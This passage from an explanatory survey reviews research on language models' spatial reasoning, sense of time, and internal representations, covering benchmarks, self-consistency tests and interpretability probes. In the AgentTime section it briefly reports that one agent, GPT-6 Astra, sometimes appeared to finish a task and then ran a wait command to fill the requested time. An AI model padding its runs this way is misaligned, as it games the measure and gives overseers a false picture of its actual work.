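| Llama 3.1 70B, grid | 92 | 92 | 87 | 82 |

The models could extract the relations from the story and read an answer off a finished layout, so their main weakness must be combining the relations, which the program did for them. Simplifying the wording didn't help. GPT-5.1 scored only 39% on ten-step questions when it worked from a bare list of the relations.

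GPT-5.1's decline looks like small errors adding up. Its score fell 7 points when questions first required combining two relations. If it got 7% of combinations wrong, it would answer about 64% of seven-step questions correctly (0.99 × 0.93⁶) and about 52% of ten-step questions. Its actual scores were 62% and 58%. With only 125 questions of each length, differences of a few points mean little.

Drawing a network of points and lines so that no lines cross requires a model to invent a layout. *PlanarBench* (2026) tests this task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 151 out of 199 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 144. Networks with more lines were harder even when the number of points was the same. Letting Moonshot's K2 reason before answering raised its score from 25 to 78.

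### Planning a route

Early tests of planning used small grids. In *Can Large Language Models Be Good Path Planners?*, Aghzal, Plaku and Yao (2023) described six-by-six grids with one to five obstacles and asked for a list of moves to a goal. GPT-4 succeeded in 50% to 54% of cases after seeing 5 to 15 worked examples, and in 76% when the prompt had it state its position after each move. It reached 96% when the researchers also told it where it was whenever an obstacle was one step ahead and allowed it up to three attempts. That figure therefore depends heavily on an outside program that tracked its position. GPT-4 did not recognise with any of these prompts that obstacles had cut the goal off completely.

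Aghzal and colleagues also trained small models on the task. The best succeeded on 98% of new six-by-six grids, but the models did badly on grids of other sizes or with more obstacles, so they had apparently learned to handle only one kind of grid.

*GRASP* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2024) scores how useful a plan is as well as whether it reaches a goal. The model sees a grid drawn in text characters, with a unit of energy in some cells. It has up to 20 steps to collect energy and bring it back to the start. Half of the 16,000 settings deduct 0.3 units per step. Tang and Kejriwal compared three models with a random walk and a greedy program that always goes for the largest immediate gain. The table shows the average energy brought back, after any deductions.

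| | All settings | No charge | 0.3 units per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy program | 0.35 | 3.14 | −2.44 |
| o1-mini | −0.31 | 2.39 | −3.02 |
| Random walk | −1.14 | 1.68 | −3.97 |
| GPT-4o | −1.21 | 1.34 | −3.76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.02 | 1.25 | −5.30 |

GPT-4o did about as well as the random walk, and o1-mini did better than the random walk but worse than the greedy program. The overall averages are hard to interpret because every agent had a net loss of energy when steps used energy, and an agent that never moved would have beaten them all. The trials where steps used no energy are a fairer measure of planning, and GPT-4o did slightly worse than random movement in those. The models also had to write the whole plan at once, without the feedback that had helped GPT-4 so much in the earlier test.

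Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025) answered the question in their paper's title, *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, with "Not yet", after models scored near chance on several classic tests of animal cognition. All of these results are now outdated, since the models are from 2024 or earlier.

### Turning an observer round

Taking another person's viewpoint requires a further calculation. Suppose Ava and Irie face each other across a table, with Ava to the south looking north and Irie to the north looking south. A cup stands at the west end. Put the middle of the table at (0, 0), Ava at (0, −1), Irie at (0, 1) and the cup at (−1, 0). If someone looks in the direction (x, y), the direction to their right is

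right = (y, −x)

Ava looks along (0, 1), so her right is (1, 0). Relative to her, the cup is at (−1, 0) − (0, −1) = (−1, 1). Multiplying the matching coordinates of these two vectors and adding the products gives (−1 × 1) + (1 × 0) = −1, and the minus sign means the cup is on her left. Irie looks along (0, −1), so her right is (−1, 0). Relative to her, the cup is at (−1, −1), which gives (−1 × −1) + (−1 × 0) = 1, so it is on her right.

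A model could get this right by applying a memorized rule that left and right are swapped for people facing each other. If Irie then walks round and stands beside Ava, facing north, the cup is on both people's left, and that rule gives the wrong answer. A good test therefore needs both arrangements.

Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* that models did much worse on viewpoint questions than on questions about single stated facts. They tested 13 models on descriptions of 100 computer-generated houses in eight languages. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got about 89% of the stated-fact questions right but only about a quarter of the viewpoint questions. GPT-4o scored 32% on viewpoint questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash 21%. Whenever a model got more than 40% of the stated-fact questions right, its viewpoint score was less than half its stated-fact score.

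People did even worse, scoring 0% on viewpoint questions in every language in a small pilot with at least three native speakers per language. Pan and colleagues conclude that the text format overloads working memory. However, participants could not take notes, and skipped questions counted as wrong, so the score may partly reflect people giving up. People who can take notes would be a better baseline, and Pan and colleagues plan to test that next.

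A stronger model nearly solved a more formal version of the task. Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial* describes a board with pieces on it, applies 10 to 200 moves and turns, and asks where a piece is or which way it faces, in absolute terms or from another viewpoint. For example, if a piece faces south and the board makes a half turn, the piece faces north. GPT-5.4 answered 99% correctly, GPT-5 74%, Claude Opus 4.1 45% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 15%. Missing or badly formatted answers counted as wrong, which may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

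### "This" and "that"

SnorkelSpatial problems include every rule and position, but ordinary speakers state very little and rely on words like "this" for something near them and "that" for something further away. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) tests whether models interpret these words as people do.

In one scene, Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a long table, with a plate of fruit near each of them and a third in the middle. The reader plays Ava, who says, "Eat that plate of fruit." Someone does, and the reader has to say which fruit is left. "That" should mean the plate near Irie, so the fruit near Ava and in the middle should remain. If Irie says "that" instead, the fruit near Ava should be gone. A fourth option, "All of the above", is wrong because someone has eaten one plate.

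The questions combined two distances, two speakers, five scenes and four kinds of wording, some with "my" or "your", making 80 questions in each language. For each language and kind of wording, 40 native speakers answered 20 questions each. The 320 participants gave 6,400 responses.

The table covers the questions that used only "this" or "that", with English results before the slash and Chinese results after it. The first four columns give the percentage of answers that fit the speaker's position, and the last gives the average percentage of "All of the above" answers.

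| | Ava (you): "this" | Ava (you): "that" | Irie: "this" | Irie: "that" | All three left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.5 / 84.5 | 81.5 / 52 | 62.5 / 86 | 64 / 53 | 0.3 / 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 / 80 | 30 / 24 | 60 / 70 | 30 / 48 | 33 / 30.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 / 0 | 34 / 6 | 48 / 0 | 24 / 0 | 39 / 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 / 48 | 10 / 10 | 36 / 36 | 16 / 10 | 48 / 35 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 22 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 4 / 2 | 46 / 61 |
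| Qwen3 Max | 20 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 80 / 65.5 |

English speakers clearly distinguished "this" from "that", but about a third of them kept to Ava's viewpoint when Irie spoke. Chinese speakers switched viewpoint easily with "this" but split almost evenly over what "that" (那) meant, whoever said it.

Wang and colleagues measured these patterns with a symmetry index, which is 0 when the answers in two conditions mirror each other exactly. When Ava said "this", 17.5% of English speakers thought that the plate near her and the middle one were left, and 76.5% chose the one near Irie and the middle one. When she said "that", the figures were 81.5% and 18.5%. The index is

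(|17.5 − 18.5| + |76.5 − 81.5|) / (17.5 + 76.5 + 81.5 + 18.5) ≈ 0.03

The index was 0.35 for Chinese speakers. When "this" stayed the same and the speaker changed, it was 0.17 for English speakers and 0.01 for Chinese speakers.

The models matched neither group. All five often answered that all three plates were left, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models don't grasp the contrast between near and far. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the models show no cultural difference and reason in an English way in both languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits that description. If answers that mention only the correct end plate and omit the middle one also count, its shares of expected answers in the two languages never differ by more than 6 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit, because it often answered quite differently in Chinese. In Chinese, it never gave the expected answer when Irie said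 "this", the question on which Chinese speakers did best. It would be more accurate to say that no model reproduced the difference between the two groups of people.

The "All of the above" answers are weaker evidence than they appear, because a cautious model might choose that option to mean that any of the plates could be the one left. Wang and colleagues argue that such caution is itself a failure to recognise the contrast between near and far. But Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the option just as often in English (48.5% on average) when the speaker said "my plate" or "your plate", which don't depend on distance. Qwen3 Max's results are better evidence for their view, because its average rate of choosing the option fell from 80% to 9.5% with those words.

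The models' answers were also unstable. In a pilot on 20 of the questions with the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "All of the above" in 7% of English answers and GPT-5.1 in 68%. In the main test, their averages over all four kinds of wording were about 47% and 31%. The study therefore gives little evidence about which model is best, though it does show a large gap between these models and people. The models saw only text, and the study used only five scenes.

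### Errors that persist in newer models

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, released its Spatial Benchmark in June 2026 to test skills that matter for games and augmented reality. According to Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, GPT-5.5 got 93.8% of the 80 questions right, Gemini 3 Flash Preview 92.5%, Kimi K2.6 90.0% and Claude Fable 5 88.8%. Nine of the 16 models made no mistakes on questions about relations between objects. The benchmark has no human baseline, and GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Fable 5 is only four questions.

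Most of the best models' errors involved directions in three dimensions. They scored 7 out of 12 on questions about vectors, and all five of GPT-5.5's mistakes were in that category. All 16 models failed to give the angle to a target with the correct sign. All 16 also failed to give the direction in which a character would step to its left, and many gave the right-hand direction instead. Programs usually find a sideways direction with a cross product, an operation on two directions whose result reverses if their order is swapped. The models often put them in the wrong order.

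This is the same left–right distinction as in the example of Ava and Irie, but the models wouldn't necessarily confuse a person's left and right in conversation. Coordinate systems differ in which order gives left, and Snap's scoring also required particular operations, such as scaling a direction to length one, so some answers that pointed in the correct direction could have failed.

In an earlier run by Snap, five of six models failed to repair a layout of screen elements floating in a scene, often because they put elements at the wrong depth or moved more than necessary. Snap also found that models became less reliable when the prompt contained a long description of a whole scene. In earlier runs, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each scored two points lower with extra reasoning. Snap's explanation is that thinking for longer can't correct a wrong assumption about which way is left. Reasoning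 did help K2 on *PlanarBench*, probably because drawing a network requires many attempts and checks.

Long sequences of changes remain difficult too. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a grid of about 250 cells in two, three or four dimensions, the rules, and up to 64 events, such as moving objects or mirroring a region. The models had to write out the final grid without tools, and one wrong cell made the whole answer wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64. That is better than the 4% expected if it had a constant 5% chance of failing at each event (0.95⁶⁴).

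Some kinds of change were much harder than others. Over sequences of 8 to 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol got 79 of 96 grids exactly right when the events relabelled connected regions, 29 when they mirrored boxes and 17 when they grew or shrank a region by one layer. At 16 events, most of its incorrect grids had five or fewer wrong cells. A model that can run code could probably avoid many of these errors by writing a short simulator.

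### Is it pattern matching over spatial words?

Chu, Azarijoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Symbolic to Geometric* that language models' spatial ability is largely pattern matching over spatial language. In their view, a model can place Paris in France because that fact appears in texts, but it has trouble telling whether one shape on a map contains another. They propose the Spatial Language Model, a version of Qwen3-8B that receives each road, building or region as a vector from a separate encoder. The models they compared it with received the same shapes as lists of coordinates, with numbers in place of names.

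| | Spatial Language Model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, points and lines in Beijing (% right) | 80.5 | 71.9 | 66.4 |
| How two US regions relate, e.g. one contains the other (% right) | 87.2 | 33.6 | 49.2 |
| Distance between points and lines in Beijing (average error) | 785 | 2,600 | 23,024 |
| Area of shapes in Beijing (average error) | 1,376 | 1,217 | 1,315 |
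| Length of lines in Los Angeles (average error) | 204 | 156 | 279 |

The Spatial Language Model was far better at relations between shapes, but the commercial models were slightly better on some questions about a single shape. The commercial models mostly answered without reasoning steps, so the test measured how well they could guess from long lists of numbers, which people couldn't do well either. Most of the Spatial Language Model's advantage seems to come from its encoder, since a simple network given the same vectors beat it on every task. As with the StepGame grids, a better input format made the questions easier.

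One of the paper's own comparisons counts against the pattern-matching claim. GPT-5.1 scored 66% on the Beijing nearest-neighbour questions when it received coordinates but only 30% when it received place names, even though coordinates contain hardly any spatial words to match. Chu and colleagues note that texts probably say little about such small local places. If so, memorised phrases can't explain the higher score with coordinates.

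The claim that language models answer spatial questions from wording alone fits small models better than large ones. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) reports that small models depended on rigidly consistent prompts and failed when the wording included an unexpected activity such as unicycling. The paper concludes that these models use sentence structure as a shortcut, and leaves the question open for large ones. In *The Missing Root*, Magnan and Kozlowski (2026) also argue that standard language models guess geometry verbally. They gave a small Qwen3 model a separate workspace for storing the positions of objects, which it used to answer questions about two-dimensional scenes. This shows that a workspace can be useful, but it is not evidence that large models lack something equivalent.

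Matching familiar phrases can't explain the strongest models' scores. SnorkelSpatial generates its boards and moves by program, so GPT-5.4 could not have scored 99% by having already read the answers. GPT-5.1 scored 58% on ten-step StepGame questions, far above the 11% expected from guessing. These models may still work entirely with symbols, updating coordinates one line at a time as a person might on paper. Test scores can't distinguish this method from the use of an internal map, which researchers have looked for in models' activations.

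## Do language models understand order, duration and the passing of time?

Time seems easier than space to learn about from text, because it has only one dimension and writers often give dates and durations. A model can learn from recipes and manuals that a kettle takes a few minutes to boil. But to tell whether a kettle that a user mentioned has boiled yet, it would also need to know how long ago the message arrived, which it can't work out from the words alone. Researchers have tested models' knowledge of how long things take for years, but have only recently begun to test whether models can tell how much time has passed.

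### Order and duration in stories

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, reasoned that models cannot perceive time directly, so they used three tests of how well models understand the timing of events in text. McTACO covers everyday knowledge, such as whether someone is more likely to have been in love "for years" or for "10 seconds". In CaTeRS, models put the events of a story in chronological order. In TempEvalQA-Bi, they answer whether one event came before another, then answer the same question with "before" and "after" swapped. The table shows GPT-4's results when given worked examples.

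| Test | What counts as right | GPT-4 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| McTACO | Every candidate answer to a question judged correctly | 50.2% | People, 75.8% |
| CaTeRS | A pair of events in the right order | 60.5% | A small model trained for the task, 77.1% |
| TempEvalQA-Bi | Both versions of a question | 67.4% | Guessing, 25% |

The other models, all from OpenAI or Meta's LLaMA family, did worse. Newer models have long since replaced all those tested, including GPT-4, so these scores are only a starting point. McTACO was the only test with a human baseline.

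Qiu and colleagues' explanation, which would also apply to newer models, was that writers often describe events out of order. In the news articles behind the third test, only 56% of event pairs appeared in the order in which they happened. For example, in "Mary got the job. She was very stressed about it", the stress came first. A model that assumed events happen in sentence order would therefore do little better than chance. They suggested that models might need perception and action to improve much further.

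### Two answers that can't both be true

Suppose a story says that Omar rang a plumber because a pipe had burst, and a model answers "yes" both when asked whether the pipe burst before Omar rang and when asked whether Omar rang before the pipe burst. The answers contradict each other because the two events can't each have happened before the other.

The two questions form a minimal pair, so a model that always answers "yes" gets one of them right. GPT-4 got both right in 151 of the 224 pairs. In 61 of the 73 pairs it failed, it contradicted itself by giving the same answer to both questions, and in the other 12 it got both wrong. Scoring each question separately would have given GPT-4 about 81%, because each contradictory pair would have earned credit for one correct answer.

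Models in *ChronoSense* (2025) were more accurate on average with "before" than with "after", although "A is before B" and "B is after A" mean the same thing. To reduce such inconsistencies, *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes putting the reversed question and the model's own answer to it into the prompt, so that the model has to resolve any conflict between its answers.

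A model can also contradict itself across several events, for example by putting A before B, B before C and C before A. A model that had one date for each event and compared the dates could not produce such a loop. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, looked for loops by asking models to compare every pair in lists of 20 real, dated items. They then found an order that fitted most of the answers and calculated the percentage of the 190 answers that conflicted with it.

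| | Art | Ancient | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 |

These loops may come from missing knowledge as much as from poor reasoning. A model that only vaguely knows the dates of ancient events might guess separately for each pair, which can produce loops. Separating the two causes requires testing the model on events it could not have learned about in training.

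### Invented events and dates

*Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) includes an example based on a list of Chelsea football coaches and their dates. Frank Lampard has one entry covering two spells in charge, the second of which ended just before Mauricio Pochettino arrived. Gemini Advanced correctly named Lampard as Pochettino's predecessor. When the researchers replaced the names with E1 to E5 but kept the dates, it wrongly chose the coach listed directly below Pochettino. The real names had probably helped it, though this is only one example.

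The main test in *Test of Time* has 2,800 questions about invented relations between invented entities, such as which entity "was the R17 of E69 in year 1932". The facts came from seven kinds of network. Averaged over all seven, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67%, GPT-4 Turbo 64% and Claude 3 Sonnet 51%. GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged from 92% on anonymised extracts from a real database to 40% on networks that linked every entity to every other.

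A newer test leaves out dates altogether. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (LRMs are large reasoning models), call their events A, B, C and so on, and treat each as an interval with a start and an end. Two intervals can be related in 13 ways, such as "before", "during" and "overlaps". Suppose the facts are that A happens during B and that B is before C. Then

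end of A < end of B < start of C

so A is before C, although no fact mentions both. The questions ask only about relations that follow from the facts in this way. The easiest have three events and two facts, and the hardest have 16 events and about 60 facts.

Zhou and colleagues also used a program to check every step of the models' written reasoning. Their main score counts an answer only if all the steps were valid. The last column below also includes right answers with at least one invalid step.

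| | Right answer, all steps valid (%) | Right answer, any steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 96.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.5 | 88.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.8 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.8 | 78.7 |

The test in the first column is probably too strict. A step passes only if it lists every relation the facts allow and no others, so "A is before B" fails if A could also have ended just as B began. The test in the second column may be too lenient, because its questions are yes-or-no and only one of the 13 possible questions about a pair has the answer "yes".

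Scores fell as the number of events grew, but most of DeepSeek-R1's drop had little to do with its understanding of time. On the hardest questions, its main score was 60.5%, or 121 of 200. On 74 of the other 79, it ran out of space before finishing its reasoning. Of the 126 questions where it finished, it got 96% right with every step valid.

There is no human baseline, and few people could keep track of 16 overlapping events without drawing them. Still, recall can't explain these results. A text-only model can work out the order of unfamiliar events, which makes it less plausible that models need perception and action to do so.

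### How long things usually take

Typical durations, by contrast, have to be recalled. Nobody can deduce how long a wedding lasts, so people learn it from experience or hearsay. TimeDial, released in 2021, tests whether a model can pick the time expression that makes sense in a conversation, and even small recent models do well on it. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) reports 92.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 85.9% for GPT-5 Nano. The same models scored 66.9% and 32.0% on Test of Time, where the entities are mostly invented. Part of that gap may come from Test of Time's strict rules about output format, to which the paper partly attributes some low scores by open models.

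To find out what such tests measure, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, trained six small open models on one set of time questions and tested them on others. Training raised scores on the same set by 7 to 23 points, but scores on a different set meant to test the same skill changed by between −3 and +1. The questions also depended more on knowledge than on calculation or logic. They conclude that current tests largely reward remembering how time typically works. A good score is therefore evidence that text contains this knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a model can tell how much time has passed.

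### A conversation without a clock

A language model computes only while it is reading or writing, and nothing in it changes between a user's messages. Unless the software around the model supplies the time, a reply sent after three seconds gives it the same input as one sent after three weeks, and it has to guess the time. *Why is 2024-01-15T10:30:00Z in 138,000 GitHub files?* (Iain, 2026) traces that timestamp to Claude 4, which writes it when it hasn't been given the date.

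Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested models that have access to the time. In each of their 1,864 conversations, an agent (a model that can use tools) has looked something up, and the user then asks a question that depends on it. If the agent checked a share price 20 seconds ago, it can repeat the figure, but after four hours it should look again. The researchers made versions of each conversation with a short, a medium and a long gap before the question, and asked people whether the agent should check again or answer directly. They kept the 3,016 cases where people clearly agreed.

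The score is a balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model checks when people would check and how often it answers directly when people would, so guessing gives 50%. Without timestamps, most of the 18 models scored near 50%, because they couldn't see how much time had passed. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%, and stating the length of the gap outright barely helped. So missing information about time was only part of the problem, since the models also used it poorly when they had it.

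The reasoning texts of Alibaba's Qwen3 models suggest why. Fewer than 4% contained a timestamp, so the models mostly weren't considering the gap. This resembles the car wash failures, in which models had a relevant fact and gave it too little weight. A general reminder that time had passed made almost no difference. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Small open models trained on people's choices improved greatly on scenarios they had not seen in training. The skill can therefore be learned from text, at least when the text records the judgements of people who experience time.

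### Guessing time from length

A model without a clock does have one clue, the amount of text. The time it takes to write a reply is

time = number of tokens × seconds per token

A 600-token reply takes 12 seconds at 0.02 seconds per token and 60 seconds at 0.1. The model can estimate the number of tokens from the text, but the time per token depends on the hardware and on how many other people are using the model.

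Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, told six open models that a chatbot generated text at a constant speed, then asked which of two replies had taken longer to generate. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time, mostly by comparing lengths. The researchers then added token counts and timestamps showing that the longer reply had taken less time. This was all the information the models needed, but Qwen2.5 7B fell to 13% and Llama 3.3 70B to 40%, because they often relied on length and disregarded the recorded times. QwQ-32B, which reasons before it answers, scored 99% with the same information.

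### Estimating their own work

A language model lacks information about its own speed, which it would need to estimate how long a task will take it. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times. Garikaparthi suggests that the models gave human-scale times for work that took them seconds.

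GPT-5 also chose the wrong task in 9 of 11 pairs where the task that sounded harder finished sooner. That is worse than guessing, so it was probably judging by how hard the tasks sounded. But there were only 11 of these pairs, and the tasks in some of them differed in duration by less than a second.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested much stronger agents on 222 tasks, including programming and research. They asked each agent to forecast how long a task would take, to estimate afterwards how long it had taken, and, in separate runs, to work for a set time. They measured errors as factors, with 1 as a perfect score. For example, an agent that guesses 20 minutes for a 10-minute run and 5 minutes for a 40-minute run is off by factors of 2 and 8, so its typical error is √(2 × 8) = 4.

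| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the task | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Estimate afterwards, time cues removed | about 2.6 | 5.4 | about 2.6 |
| Working for a requested time | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 63% | 39% | 4% |

The estimates made afterwards show the effect of missing information most clearly. GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error was only 1.07 when the record of the run contained timestamps and tool running times, but rose to 5.4 when those cues were removed. The agents had been reading the time from the record. The test covered only 23 tasks, and most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short science questions. Without those questions, the errors after removing the cues were between 1.4 and 2.0.

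Most of the forecasts were too long. Sol overestimated by a factor of about three on average. Its forecasts rose almost in proportion to the true times, so dividing them all by three would remove much of the error. That pattern fits an agent that can judge how big a task is but doesn't know its own speed. People, by contrast, usually underestimate how long their own work will take.

### Having a clock and using it

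Working for a requested time is a different kind of task, because the agents could check a clock at any point. Claude Fable 5.1 ran too long on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, it worked only 1.9 times longer, while GPT-6 Astra worked 12.1 times longer. Most of this gap remained when each model ran in the other company's agent software, so the difference comes mainly from the models.

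Fable mostly stopped when the task was finished, so its misses don't show that it misjudged the time. It followed requests much better on open-ended work, where there was always something left to improve. Astra's punctuality is also less impressive than it looks, because in 14 of 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, it appeared to finish and then ran a command to wait until the time was up.

Negotiation experiments show more directly that telling a model how much time is left doesn't ensure that it acts soon enough. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents often failed to reach a deal when the prompt stated a time limit only once. The same model could reach one when the limit was a number of turns, or when every turn began with a short reminder that the matter was urgent. This reminder contained no numbers but worked better than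 a countdown of the time remaining. Agents given the countdown didn't make concessions soon enough.

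## What inside a language model corresponds to things in the world?

Researchers examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token, to find out whether a model that correctly answers that the cup is on Ava's left has an internal map of the table.

### How a probe works

A probe is a simple statistical model that researchers train to read a property from those numbers. To build one for latitude, they feed a language model thousands of place names and record the activations at the last token of each name, at one chosen layer. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers there. They then fit one weight per number, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to each place's true latitude:

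latitude ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆ + b

Finally they apply the weights to names that played no part in the fitting. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

Suppose three new places lie at 60°, 40° and 20° north and the probe predicts 50°, 40° and 30°. Its squared errors add up to 200. Predicting the average, 40°, every time would give 800, so R² is 1 − 200/800 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does worse than predicting the average scores below 0.

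A high R² when predicting latitude from a language model's activations shows that the activations contain information about latitude, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, even though the child doesn't use those bones to answer when asked how old they are.

A probe may also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026), a decoder recovered the state of the world in short computer-generated stories from Qwen2.5-7B's activations with 98.1% accuracy. The same decoder reached 98.5% when it received only each sentence's word vectors, before the model had processed them. Since the decoder could track the events without Qwen's processing, its accuracy is weak evidence about what Qwen had computed.

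### Colour words in models that have never seen colour

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether three early text-only models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) arrange colour words in a similar way to the colours in CIELAB, a colour space where the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people. They used 330 colour samples, each of which 51 people had named in an earlier study.

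A representational similarity analysis compared how language models represent the 18 most common colour words with the colours' positions in CIELAB. When the words appeared in simple sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA had rank correlations of 0.24 and 0.23 with CIELAB, which are low but unlikely to be due to chance. A linear probe also predicted a colour sample's position in CIELAB from the words people had used for it. It explained up to 78 percentage points more of the variation than the same probe trained on shuffled colours.

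Much simpler statistics gave most of the same match. Word vectors from fastText scored 0.23 on the first check and 72 points on the second, where plain counts of neighbouring words scored 70 to 72. Abdou and colleagues conclude that the language models match colour space more closely, but the advantage is only a few points, and the models' figures come from their best layers. There is firmer evidence that text contains a fair amount of information about how colours relate to each other.

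Language models' information about colour seems to come from varied use of colour words. The models' representations of words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception, less well, and those of words that describe many different things matched it better. Appearing often in plain statements like "the banana is yellow" made no measurable difference.

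### Places and dates in Llama-2

The best-known probes are from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which used the text-only Llama-2 models and names including those of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures. The table gives R² on names not used to train the probes.

| What the probe predicted | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Position of places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
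| Position of places in the US | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Position of places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

These scores don't establish that the model has a map. It might have only a separate yes/no feature for each country. A probe for latitude could then give "in Norway" a weight of 64 and "in Chile" a weight of −35, and place every town near the middle of its country. The geography would be in the probe, which learned it from the true coordinates.

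Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection themselves and tested it by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself. Random predictions would give 0.5. Leaving countries out raised the 70B model's error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence that the model has learned positions.

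Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the analysis with fixed vectors in place of the model's activations. GloVe and fastText supply word vectors. Wikipedia2Vec also has one vector per Wikipedia article, so Paris in France and Paris in Texas have different vectors. The table covers the places and people with an article vector.

| | R² for latitude / longitude | Typical error in position | R² for year of death |
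|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors did about as well as Llama-2-7B on dates. Llama was clearly more precise on places, mostly because it identified the right country. A predictor given only the country scores 0.96 or more. Within countries, Llama's predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only about 0.35. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every set of vectors did worse than guessing the average position.

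The results show that a good probe score is not enough to establish that a model has a map, but Barenholtz doesn't claim that models lack maps. The comparison favours the article vectors in one way, because they come with the right place already identified, while Llama must identify it from the name. The comparison also included no model larger than Llama-2-7B.

### Why word counts contain a calendar

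Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how such patterns can arise from word counts. Methods like GloVe choose vectors so that multiplying two words' vectors number by number, and adding up the products, roughly gives a score for how much the words attract each other:

wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ log( P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) )

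Here P(i, j) is how often the two words appear near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are how often each appears. Suppose the score for two seasons depends only on how far apart they are, and is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. Apart from rotations and reflections, only one arrangement gives those scores: spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The seasons form a square in calendar order, although that order was not an input to the method. The twelve months form a circle for the same reason. Years, which don't repeat, form a curved line from which a linear probe can read the date.

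The circle of months largely survived when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. The use of many other words, such as "snow", also varies with the time of year, and these words are enough to keep the months in order.

A model can learn to represent the calendar in its activations from text alone, but the text follows the calendar because its writers live through the seasons. On the causal theory of reference, this link to the seasons satisfies the requirement that a state carry information, but leaves open whether training selected the state to carry that information.

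### One word for the scene, another for speech

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to watch a link between words and scenes form. Their main data came from CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with children, with notes on what was happening. For example, a note might record that the child takes a book from her mother, after which the child says something about a book.

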